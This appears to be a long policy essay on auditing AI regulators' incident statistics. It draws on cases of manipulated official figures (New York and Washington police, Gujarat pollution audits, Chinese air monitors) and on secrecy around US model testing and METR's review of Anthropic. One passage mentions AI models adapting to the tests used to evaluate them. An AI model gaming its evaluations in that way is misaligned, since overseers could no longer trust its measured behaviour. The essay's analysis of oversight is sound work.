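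Outside records sometimes support police statistics. In *The City that Became Safe*, Zimring (2011) checked New York's crime figures from 1990 to 2009 against other sources. The police count of homicides followed the health department's almost perfectly. Car theft fell by 94 per cent according to the police and by just over 90 per cent according to insurance claims. For every 100 cars stolen in 1990, the police figures therefore imply six in 2009, while the insurers' figures imply nearly ten. Police under-recording, false insurance claims or a change in how many owners had theft cover could explain this gap.

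### Suspicious patterns inside the official figures

Officials can alter some categories more easily than others, so an analyst can check whether the easily altered ones fall faster than the rest. The Police Foundation's figures for separate offences show this pattern, using an older version of the ratio of recorded to reported crimes. The ratio fell from 1.24 in 2003–04 to about 0.6 at its lowest for criminal damage to vehicles, but only from 0.99 to 0.84 for vehicle theft and related offences. Owners usually insist on a police record when they want an insurer to pay for a stolen car, but may not bother over a scratched door. Similarly, American police forces labelled more rapes unfounded after adopting Compstat, but not more murders.

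Such a contrast can arise without gaming, though the figures would still be wrong. For example, a police force short of staff might decide to spend less time on minor damage, and its officers might then record less of it without considering the statistics.

Another warning sign is a cluster of values just below a threshold. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, studied Washington after Jerry Wilson became police chief in 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. The FBI's main crime index then counted only thefts of $50 or more. A newspaper reporter, Patrick Collins, found thefts that the police had valued at about $49, although insurers had paid some of the victims several hundred dollars more than that.

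The police replied that stolen goods are hard to value because they are gone, and that officers had always made mistakes. Seidman and Couzens therefore tested whether undervaluation had become more common by comparing the monthly numbers of serious thefts (above $50) and minor thefts (below $50). Before Wilson's appointment, the two rose and fell together, with about 1.2 additional minor thefts for each additional serious one. Afterwards the figure was only 0.3, and the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Recorded serious thefts fell from 11,508 in 1969 to 9,414 in 1970. Their share of all thefts also fell, although in other large cities that share was generally rising as inflation pushed the price of more goods above $50.

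Better policing is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because it would have had to deter expensive thefts but not cheap ones. The police had a more plausible explanation, which was that stations used to record many petty thefts in a separate complaint book for minor matters such as dog bites. Wilson had ordered them to stop in November 1969, and moving those thefts into the crime records would have made minor theft appear to rise. But when Seidman and Couzens removed all thefts of less than $5, which the police had said were the main type in the books, the pattern hardly changed.

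Their evidence has gaps. The complaint books may also have contained some thefts worth $10 or $20, and the authors admit that their statistical test was not entirely satisfactory. The insurance payments have an innocent explanation, since an insurer may pay for a new television while an officer estimates the value of the old one. But together, the reporter's cases and the monthly figures make a good case that undervaluation increased under Wilson.

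Prices can also cause clusters, because shops sell many goods for $49.99. An analyst can test this if the threshold changes. If the cluster at $49 disappears after the FBI starts to count all thefts, the threshold probably caused it. If the cluster remains, shop prices are the more likely cause.

The same checks could work for AI incidents. If companies underestimated damage to stay below the $1,000 reporting threshold for minor self-driving crashes, the American regulator might see surprisingly few reports of damage between $1,000 and $1,100. It wouldn't see a cluster of $950 estimates, because companies would not send them. A regulator's own decisions could also show up in the data, for example as a sudden fall in the share of reports it classifies as serious after a new director arrives. But a company that has just started reporting may send in dozens of trivial faults, which would lower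 that share much as the contents of the complaint books did in Washington.

### Measuring AI harms from outside

No national statistics office appears to run a survey of AI harms that resembles the Crime Survey. The closest equivalent is the 2025 edition of *How do people feel about AI?*, by two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About two-thirds of respondents said they had encountered some AI-related harm at least a few times. The most common kinds included false information and deepfakes. This figure is not comparable with a regulator's register, because merely seeing a deepfake would not be a reportable incident under any of the laws described earlier.

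A more useful survey would ask people what happened to them, what they lost, and whether they told the company or a regulator. It would need to be large. If one adult in 1,000 suffered serious harm from an AI system in a year, a survey the size of the Crime Survey would find about 31 of them, and chance could change that number by about a third in either direction. The survey would also miss people who do not know that AI was involved, such as most job applicants rejected by hiring software in New York. Hospital records have the same limitation, since a doctor can treat an injury without learning that software contributed to it.

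The main outside sources at present are therefore lists of incidents that people have written about. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public. Its editors decide which to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the news and group articles about the same event.

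| List | Where entries come from | What counts | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Alleged harms and near-harms that involve an AI system | Harms that nobody has written about |
| OECD monitor | Automated searches of the news | Harms, and separately hazards that could plausibly lead to harm | Harms that the news ignores |
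| EU register for high-risk systems | Reports from the companies that provide them | Serious incidents, as the AI Act defines them | Milder harms, and events that companies don't notice or don't report |
| California register | Reports from frontier developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Most harms that fall short of death, injury or catastrophic risk |

The totals of these lists are not comparable. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the incident may enter both news-based lists and neither official register. If a company discovers a dangerous fault in an unreleased model, the reverse may happen. If the AI Incident Database added 500 incidents in a year and a regulator accepted ten, the regulator would not necessarily have missed 490, because most of the 500 might be too minor or have happened in another country. Before comparing the two counts, an analyst would have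 to pick out the database entries that meet the regulator's legal definition.

News-based lists also over-represent the kinds of events journalists like to cover. Anchan, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Gun Violence Archive and Public Police Data as Comprehensive Sources*, measured this bias for shootings. They searched an archive compiled from media reports for 766 patients whom a Boston hospital treated for gunshot wounds between 2019 and 2023. The archive included 95 of the 96 patients who died but only 70 per cent of those who survived. It also included 92 per cent of patients from shootings with several victims, compared with 67 per cent of those who were the only person hurt.

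AI incident lists probably have a similar bias. Reporters will usually cover a death that a family blames on a chatbot, but they are less likely to hear about a benefits system that underpays several hundred people by a small amount. The total may also rise only because newspapers have become more interested in AI.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a regulator lists 60 serious incidents in a year. An independent database contains 40 that meet the same definition, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The regulator therefore has 12 of the database's 40 incidents, or 30 per cent. If it also has 30 per cent of all incidents, its 60 are 30 per cent of the total:

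total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. The usual correction for small samples gives a 95 per cent range of about 120 to 265 for the total number of incidents.

The formula assumes that an incident's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Publicity breaks this assumption, because a news story can put an incident into the database and also prompt a company to report it or an official to ask about it. The table shows how a true total of 360 incidents could produce the same counts of 60, 40 and 12.

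| | Publicised incidents | Other incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| On the regulator's list | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| In the database | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On both | 11 | 1 | 12 |

Both lists are much more likely to include publicised incidents, so they overlap more than they would by chance. The large overlap makes the regulator's list look more complete than it is, and the formula gives 200 instead of 360. An analyst who knew which incidents had received publicity could apply the formula to each group separately and get 33 × 30 ÷ 11 = 90 publicised incidents and 27 × 10 ÷ 1 = 270 unpublicised ones. But the second estimate depends on a single match, and would have been 135 if there had been two.

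The Boston data show the problem in a real case, because the hospital knew the true number of its patients. The media archive had 563 of them, public police data had 685, and 512 were in both. The formula gives 563 × 685 ÷ 512, or about 753 patients, but there were 766. It implies that 17 people were missing from both sources, when 30 were. Both sources were less likely to include patients who walked into the hospital than those who came by ambulance, which probably explains part of the error. The estimate was still close because the two lists together covered almost everyone, and AI incident lists are unlikely to be nearly as complete.

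The estimate can also be too high. If companies mostly tell the regulator about faults in unreleased models, while the database mostly covers harm to consumers, the lists will overlap very little even if each includes most incidents of its own kind.

Missed matches also inflate the estimate, and California's anonymised summaries will make them likely. If an analyst recognised only eight of the 12 matches in the example, the formula would give 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300 incidents instead of 200. An auditor with confidential access to the names would avoid this error.

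## Who appoints, pays and protects the auditors

An audit of case files can be worthless, even if the auditor knows exactly how to do it, when the audited body chooses the files, pays the auditor or can end the auditor's career. New York and Washington both had reasonable methods of checking, but the police controlled them. New York's police picked the precincts where the 2013 committee interviewed officers, and Washington's police closed the unit that made the final decision on how to classify a crime.

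The best evidence on how much this control matters comes from studies of pollution, where researchers can check official figures against a second measurement of a factory's smoke or satellite measurements of the haze over a city.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit team to 15 factories a year, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off firms that filed false reports.

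Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories, auditors and the board all considered the audit results unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average for an audit. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

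With the board's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
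- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Each visit had a one-in-five chance of a repeat check by engineers, so an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of facing at least one. A single mismatch proved little because a factory's pollution varies from day to day, so the researchers scored each auditor by averaging the gaps across pollutants. An auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still look accurate on that score.

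Late in the second year, the engineers also visited factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only about 56 per cent were. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Such a reading makes a factory look legal without making it look suspiciously clean, much as a valuation of $49 once kept thefts in Washington out of the main crime index.

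Under the new system, the gap between auditors and engineers shrank from 29 percentage points to about five, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance less often at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

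Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the overall estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts and many remained above the limit. This is consistent with the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

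The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no extra work. Repeat checks would achieve less if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

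### When the audited party is a public authority

In Gujarat, the regulator wanted accurate figures about the factories it oversaw, and it could act on them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. If an AI regulator is the one being audited, the legislature or minister above it has to want accurate figures, and a minister who has promised results may prefer flattering ones. A legislature also can't impose penalties like those used in Gujarat, so it has to rely on publicity, budgets and appointments.

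The auditors' work would also be harder to check, because a legal term such as "loss of control" is less exact than a pollution reading from a chimney. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Far fewer firms are likely to understand frontier AI, and some of those will want work from the regulator or the companies it oversees.

A 2011 reform in Italy stopped mayors from choosing the professional auditors who approve their municipality's accounts and had the state draw them at random instead. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare those that had switched with those still waiting.

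Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 57 per cent won a second term. Afterwards, both figures fell to about 1 per cent. Municipalities' net budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent. They also raised over 20 per cent more from the local property tax, mainly by taxing property that had previously gone untaxed. The improvement came from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

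This is good evidence that independent auditors can change how a public authority behaves. But Vannutelli measured municipal finances, not the honesty of published statistics, and Italian auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them. The reform also proved easy to weaken. In December 2019, large municipalities negotiated the return of their right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

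### China's air monitors

China's central government tried to remove local officials from the reporting of air pollution. City environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. City leaders' promotions depended partly on these readings. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

In 2012, cities began connecting their monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to the central government and the public in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2020), Greenstone, He and colleagues examined 654 stations in 123 cities around the day each city switched. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the equipment for measuring it stayed the same.

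Reported PM10 rose immediately by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze did not change. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for the official deadline. Some of the cities that switched early might have picked a season with cleaner air to hide the jump.

The exact size of the understatement is less certain. Greenstone and colleagues used satellite and weather data to estimate what the old readings should have been, and got a figure 29 per cent above the reported average. Only 33 of the 74 cities with nearly continuous data had a statistically clear jump in readings. Understatement was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, but a measure of officials' corruption convictions did little to predict it. This fits the idea that officials altered the figures where accurate ones would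 have hurt them most.

An AI regulator's intake log could work similarly, with software that copies each report to an outside auditor as it arrives. The auditor would still miss unreported incidents, because no sensor measures AI harm the way a monitor measures dust.

Automation did not end the problem in China, because officials could still interfere with the air that reached the sensor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes local authorities spraying water near monitoring stations, and officials in Xi'an stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. The central government therefore hired six private firms in 2016 to run the stations. It decided which cities each firm would cover and paid the firms itself, which were two of the protections used in Gujarat.

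But cities could still buy other things from the firm that ran their monitors. In the quarters after the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to sign a contract with its own monitoring firm, beyond any change for the other five firms. The starting level was 12.5 per cent. After a city signed its first such contract, reported pollution fell by between 3 and 5 per cent, while satellite readings stayed the same. The contracts increased mainly in cities whose party secretary was young enough for promotion. Officials also took less action against polluters near the stations, presumably because they no longer needed cleaner air to get a better reading.

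Nobody observed a city and a firm making a deal, so the evidence for one is the timing. After a city hired its monitoring firm, pollution readings fell only on the instruments that firm controlled. Officials might have hired the firm just because they had got to know it, but that would not explain the fall in readings. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the central government could have restricted these side contracts, although fewer firms might then have bid for the monitoring work.

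Nobody has yet applied Gujarat's four rules to an AI regulator. The table shows how a legislature might apply them and how each rule could fail.

| Rule in Gujarat | Version for an AI regulator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The legislature's audit office draws the auditor from a list of qualified firms | The regulator decides which firms qualify |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The legislature pays enough for auditors to read whole case files | The regulator buys other services from the auditor |
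| Repeat checks on a fifth of readings | A second team reclassifies a fifth of the audited cases | The second team sees the first team's answers |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more if their answers match the second team's | Auditors guess the expected answer when a definition is unclear |

### A statistics authority that can withdraw its approval

An audit is easier to ignore if a bad result has no consequences. In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation decides which official figures are accredited as trustworthy, so it can publicly penalise a bad result by removing that label. The regulator is part of the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament, not the minister in charge of the police. It removed the label from police crime figures in 2014, after an assessment found evidence that the underlying records might be unreliable.

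The Office for National Statistics (ONS) continued to publish the figures without the label. This was sensible, since readers kept the data and gained a warning. But the whole set of statistics lost the label, including figures from forces that recorded crime well. The penalty also fell on ONS, which could do little about the errors because it is two steps removed from the police and does not see individual crime records. The Home Office, which collects them, had only a limited understanding of how forces checked their own data, according to the regulator's 2024 review.

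The figures became more accurate after 2014. The inspections that began that year probably contributed more than the label did, because inspectors could tell a particular chief constable how many crimes the force had missed. The label may still have kept up the pressure on the Home Office and ONS. Ten years later, the regulator made ten recommendations and expected the critical problems to be fixed before it would reassess the figures.

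AI regulators currently have less to lose, because their published totals have no accreditation that a statistics authority could withdraw. A legislature could change that by requiring them to publish their main counts as official statistics.

### Cutting the link between figures and careers

In 1998, after hearings about aggressive tax collection, the US Congress tried to remove the motive for distorting enforcement statistics at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Section 1204 of that year's IRS reform act forbids managers to use enforcement results, such as the amount of tax collected or property seized, to evaluate employees or set quotas. Managers must instead consider whether employees treat taxpayers fairly, and supervisors must certify every quarter whether they have followed the ban. The IRS can still count its enforcement results and publish the totals.

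Congress requires the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog outside the IRS's management, to audit the agency's compliance every year. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) found 29 breaches of the fairness requirement because documents were missing or unsigned. TIGTA made five recommendations and lists four as open.

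An unsigned form is a minor fault, and the kind that an audit of documents finds most easily. If a manager only says aloud that the team's seizures look low this month, TIGTA has no written record to review. The annual audit can therefore show whether enforcement results have disappeared from written appraisals, but it is less able to detect managers who still take them into account.

An AI regulator could easily adopt a similar rule, for example by banning counts of fines or closed cases from investigators' appraisals. The rule would relieve less of the pressure on the head of the agency, who would still have to defend those totals when asking the legislature for money and could pass the pressure down to staff.

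### What happened to Adrian Schoolcraft

Investigators often learn about spoken instructions only because an insider reports them. Adrian Schoolcraft, a police officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded roll calls at which supervisors gave orders, including a 2009 instruction not to take reports from certain robbery victims.

On 31 October 2009, senior officers came to Schoolcraft's home. According to Silverman and Eterno, who studied the evidence as expert witnesses for Schoolcraft, a police chief ordered officers to take him into custody as an emotionally disturbed person, and they took him to hospital against his will. A fire department lieutenant at the scene had judged him potentially disturbed and said he could not refuse medical care. But the department had already taken away his guns, he sounded lucid on the recording, and a police psychologist had said he was not a danger to himself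 or others.

The captain who wrote the official report mentioned the copies of crime reports in Schoolcraft's apartment but not the tape recorder that officers had found running on him. The officers missed a second recorder, which captured the whole encounter. Without that recording, a court would have had to weigh one suspended officer's word against that of several senior officers.

The department's Quality Assurance Division later confirmed Schoolcraft's allegations about crime reports, but the public learned of this only when a journalist obtained the findings in 2012. The city settled his lawsuit for $600,000 in 2015. Silverman and Eterno were working for Schoolcraft's side, so their account of the hospital episode calls for some caution. The internal inquiry is stronger evidence about the crime figures, because the department would have benefited if he had been wrong.

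Two other officers also suffered for speaking out about manipulated figures, according to Silverman and Eterno. The department suspended Adyl Polanco, and it moved Sergeant Robert Borrelli from a quiet precinct where he had worked for many years to the Bronx right after he made his allegations. Managers can usually find an official reason for a transfer, but colleagues who saw what happened to all three would have thought carefully before coming forward.

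The whistleblower channels in AI law, such as the one at the EU's AI Office, mostly serve people who work for AI companies. An official who believed that the Office was miscounting complaints would need to report it to someone outside the Office. To help Schoolcraft, such an outsider would have needed the power to open the files, publish the findings and block a suspension or compulsory medical examination until the inquiry was over.

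### Expiry dates and evaluators with different incentives

Even a well-protected metric may stop measuring what it should. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that this is inevitable in AI because developers and the models themselves adapt to any test, so a better test only delays the problem. They therefore want oversight bodies to examine their own measurements as carefully as they examine AI systems.

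Under one proposal, independent reviewers would periodically check whether each metric still tracks what it was designed to measure. Several evaluators with different incentives would do the measuring, so that a company couldn't escape scrutiny by winning over one of them. Every major evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause, which would make a benchmark invalid after a set time unless someone showed that it still worked. Warning signs that a benchmark no longer works include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes do not.

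Gasser and colleagues write mainly about tests of AI models, but the same rules could cover a regulator's figures about its own work. For example, a count of completed evaluations might expire after three years unless outsiders confirmed that the agency had not started to favour short, easy tests.

The essay's evidence shows that metrics decay and that unchecked measurements mislead, but it does not test whether expiry dates or additional evaluators would solve the problem. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard benchmarks had ended up in the model's training data. Volkswagen designed cars that recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred images in 1990 because the instruments used to check its mirror were faulty and nobody had made an effective independent check.

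Evidence from other fields better supports adding evaluators. The engineers in Gujarat, the satellites over China and the household crime survey in England and Wales all revealed errors in the official figures, and the people who ran these checks did not stand to gain from a flattering answer. However, several evaluators are not enough if they share a weakness. China had six monitoring firms, but cities could offer contracts to all of them.

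The case for giving metrics expiry dates rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. But when a metric is replaced, readers can't compare the new one directly with the old, as changes to the police recording rules have shown. A regulator might also let a metric lapse just as it became embarrassing. An outside body should therefore decide when to retire a metric, and the regulator should publish the old and new versions side by side for at least a year.

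### Whether officials would do less without targets

Some officials may work less if nobody judges them on numbers. In Eckhouse's model, the official idles when the supervisor rarely checks. The IRS's record gives this objection some support, because its property seizures fell from about 10,000 in 1997 to 161 in 1999.

Idleness is only one possible explanation for that collapse. The 1998 act also added legal steps before a seizure and required the IRS to dismiss employees for certain misconduct, so cautious employees had good reason to hold back. Some of the earlier seizures may also have been unjustified, and the total alone is not enough to tell how much of the lost enforcement was useful.

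England's removal of national police targets in 2010 provides little evidence about whether police become idle without targets. Forces such as Kent and West Yorkshire still faced pressure to meet numbers, and police budgets were shrinking, so any fall in arrests or solved cases could have come from having fewer officers. Abolishing a national target does not seem to be enough to restore honest figures, since the crime survey suggests that police recording kept getting worse until about 2013.

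Gujarat kept up the pressure on auditors without rewarding a particular result by paying them more for being right, whether the factory turned out to be clean or dirty. An AI regulator's managers could similarly answer for how often outside reviewers agree with their staff's decisions and how many case files have sat untouched for months. The count of untouched files would expose officials who idle, and the agreement rate could expose those who rush through easy cases to look busy.

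## Auditing AI regulators when harms are rare and evidence is secret

Police inspectors in England and Wales had plenty of records to sample because the public reports crimes every day. An AI regulator may accept only a few dozen serious incidents a year. The inspectors could also listen to recorded calls, but much of the evidence about an AI incident is on a developer's computers, and the developer or the government may have good reasons to keep it secret. An auditor who copied the police method unchanged would often learn very little.

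### What 20 clean files can show

Suppose an auditor draws 20 files at random from a large register, rechecks them and finds no downgrading. If officials had downgraded a share p of all files, each file in the sample would have a 1 − p chance of being sound, and the chance that all 20 were sound would be (1 − p)²⁰. The auditor wants the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5 per cent chance:

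(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If officials had downgraded about 14 per cent of the register, one audit in 20 would still find nothing. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 14 per cent, though the true rate may well be zero.

| Files rechecked, with no downgrading found | Highest rate that the result leaves open |
|---|---|
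| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every downgraded file. An auditor who recognises only four in five would have to raise the 14 per cent to about 17 per cent.

A clean sample rules out more errors when the whole group is small. If a regulator has files on 30 serious incidents and an auditor finds nothing wrong in 20 of them, at most two of the other ten are likely to be wrong, because with three bad files among the 30, the chance of a clean sample would be only 3 per cent. But an auditor who has already read 20 files may as well read the last ten and remove the doubt.

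### Years without a disaster

A year without an AI disaster is weak evidence that a regulator is effective, though its supporters may cite it. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster each year without good oversight, and good oversight halves it. The chance of a year without a disaster is then 95 per cent under a good regulator and 90 per cent under a useless one. Someone who was initially 50 per cent confident that the regulator was good should be about 51 per cent confident after one such year.

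Ten years without a disaster would raise that confidence to about 63 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take 55 such years. By then, the AI systems would be very different from the ones the regulator started with. These probabilities are invented, but the problem remains whenever disasters are unlikely under both good and bad oversight. Burglary is common enough for police chiefs to see whether it falls from one year to the next. AI disasters are too rare for that, so an AI regulator's auditor has to examine how officials handled smaller incidents, which are more common.

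### The American framework for testing models

Secrecy can stop an auditor from reading even a few files. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September for information about the framework, the legal authority for it and the companies taking part.

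The government soon sent 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

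The government did supply an index of the records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The records are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, and 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework.

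An auditor can learn that much from an index, but not which models the framework covers or what it requires. Without the number of covered models, the auditor can't tell from a count of tests what share of them was tested. If the American testing centre announced 12 evaluations under the framework, it could have tested every model it was supposed to, or 12 out of 30.

The government withheld most of the records, mainly on the grounds that releasing them could gravely damage national security. It also cited confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations. Some of these claims may be sound, since a list of customers with early access to a powerful model would interest foreign spies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them. Withholding the records would hide an inflated count as well as legitimate secrets, but it is not evidence that anyone has inflated a count.

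### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An evaluator with access can learn much more, but may be unable to prove its findings to anyone else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was assessing a developer, not a regulator, but a regulator's auditor would face the same obstacles when the regulator's files contain a developer's secrets.

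Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or three times.

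Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

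Readers can still examine one part of the case. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The public has to trust METR on the evidence that would narrow these estimates.

Several of METR's choices make it easier to trust. It had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Its only compensation from Anthropic was free use of the company's models for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

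But Anthropic still decided what METR could check. Partway through, the company dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could report that the examination was dropped, but not how the computing power was divided. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A public auditor would need a legal right to finish any check it starts.

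Access did allow METR to challenge Anthropic's judgement. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

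Other METR reviews have needed fewer redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review entirely but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review relied only on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes an exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also leaves out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Evaluators who see more may be able to publish less, but a handful of reviews can't establish that.

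Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report and suggests that Congress should demand the full version. Similarly, a legislature could let a committee read in private what a regulator's auditor can't publish.

A deeper objection to auditing in this field comes from Cotra (2026), who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing has run ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. If a regulator records a model as "low risk", an auditor can't repeat that judgement the way an inspector can repeat a decision about burglary. The objection is persuasive for judgements of that kind, but it is much weaker for whether a complaint arrived, someone was hurt or a test took place, and most of a regulator's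 statistics depend on facts like these.

### Who can audit AI oversight bodies now

Public audit offices already have legal powers over the main AI oversight bodies, although none of those powers was designed for AI.

| Auditor | AI oversight bodies it can examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | The European Commission, including its AI Office | It can publish criticism but cannot impose a penalty |
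| UK National Audit Office | The AI Security Institute, through the government department that houses it | It may not question the merits of government policy |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | CAISSI, the federal testing centre, and other federal agencies | The White House can block lawsuits over some records |
| State auditors | State bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services | They have little access to federal agencies or to companies' own files |

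The European Court of Auditors mainly examines how the EU spends its money, but it also looks at enforcement. In 2024 it published an audit of how the Commission handles cases against member states that break EU law, including how long the cases take to close. It could audit AI cases in the same way once there are enough of them.

In the United States, GAO may be able to see records that the government refused to give Protect Democracy. The exemptions in the freedom of information law limit what the public can demand. GAO works for Congress and has its own right to agency records. It can sue an agency that refuses, but the White House can stop the suit by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work and that the record falls under certain exemptions in that law. One of these protects internal deliberations, and the government has already cited it for the testing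 framework.

GAO is even less able to get records from the White House. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit over the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. This could matter for AI testing, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that Commerce Department staff at CAISSI have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal instructions may also leave no documents for an auditor to find.

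No national audit office is known to have checked an AI oversight body's published figures in 2025 or 2026. GAO has examined other questions about AI, such as how federal agencies buy it, the subject of *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). The closest example is still the New York State Comptroller's audit of how New York City enforces its hiring law, which checked the quality of enforcement more than the statistics.

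From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Such an audit can show that a company ignored its own safety rules, but not whether officials recorded the company's incident reports correctly. The results would still help a regulator's auditor. If a developer's audit mentioned 12 incidents and the regulator's register contained nine, the auditor should ask what happened to the other three.

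### An audit plan for 400 incident reports

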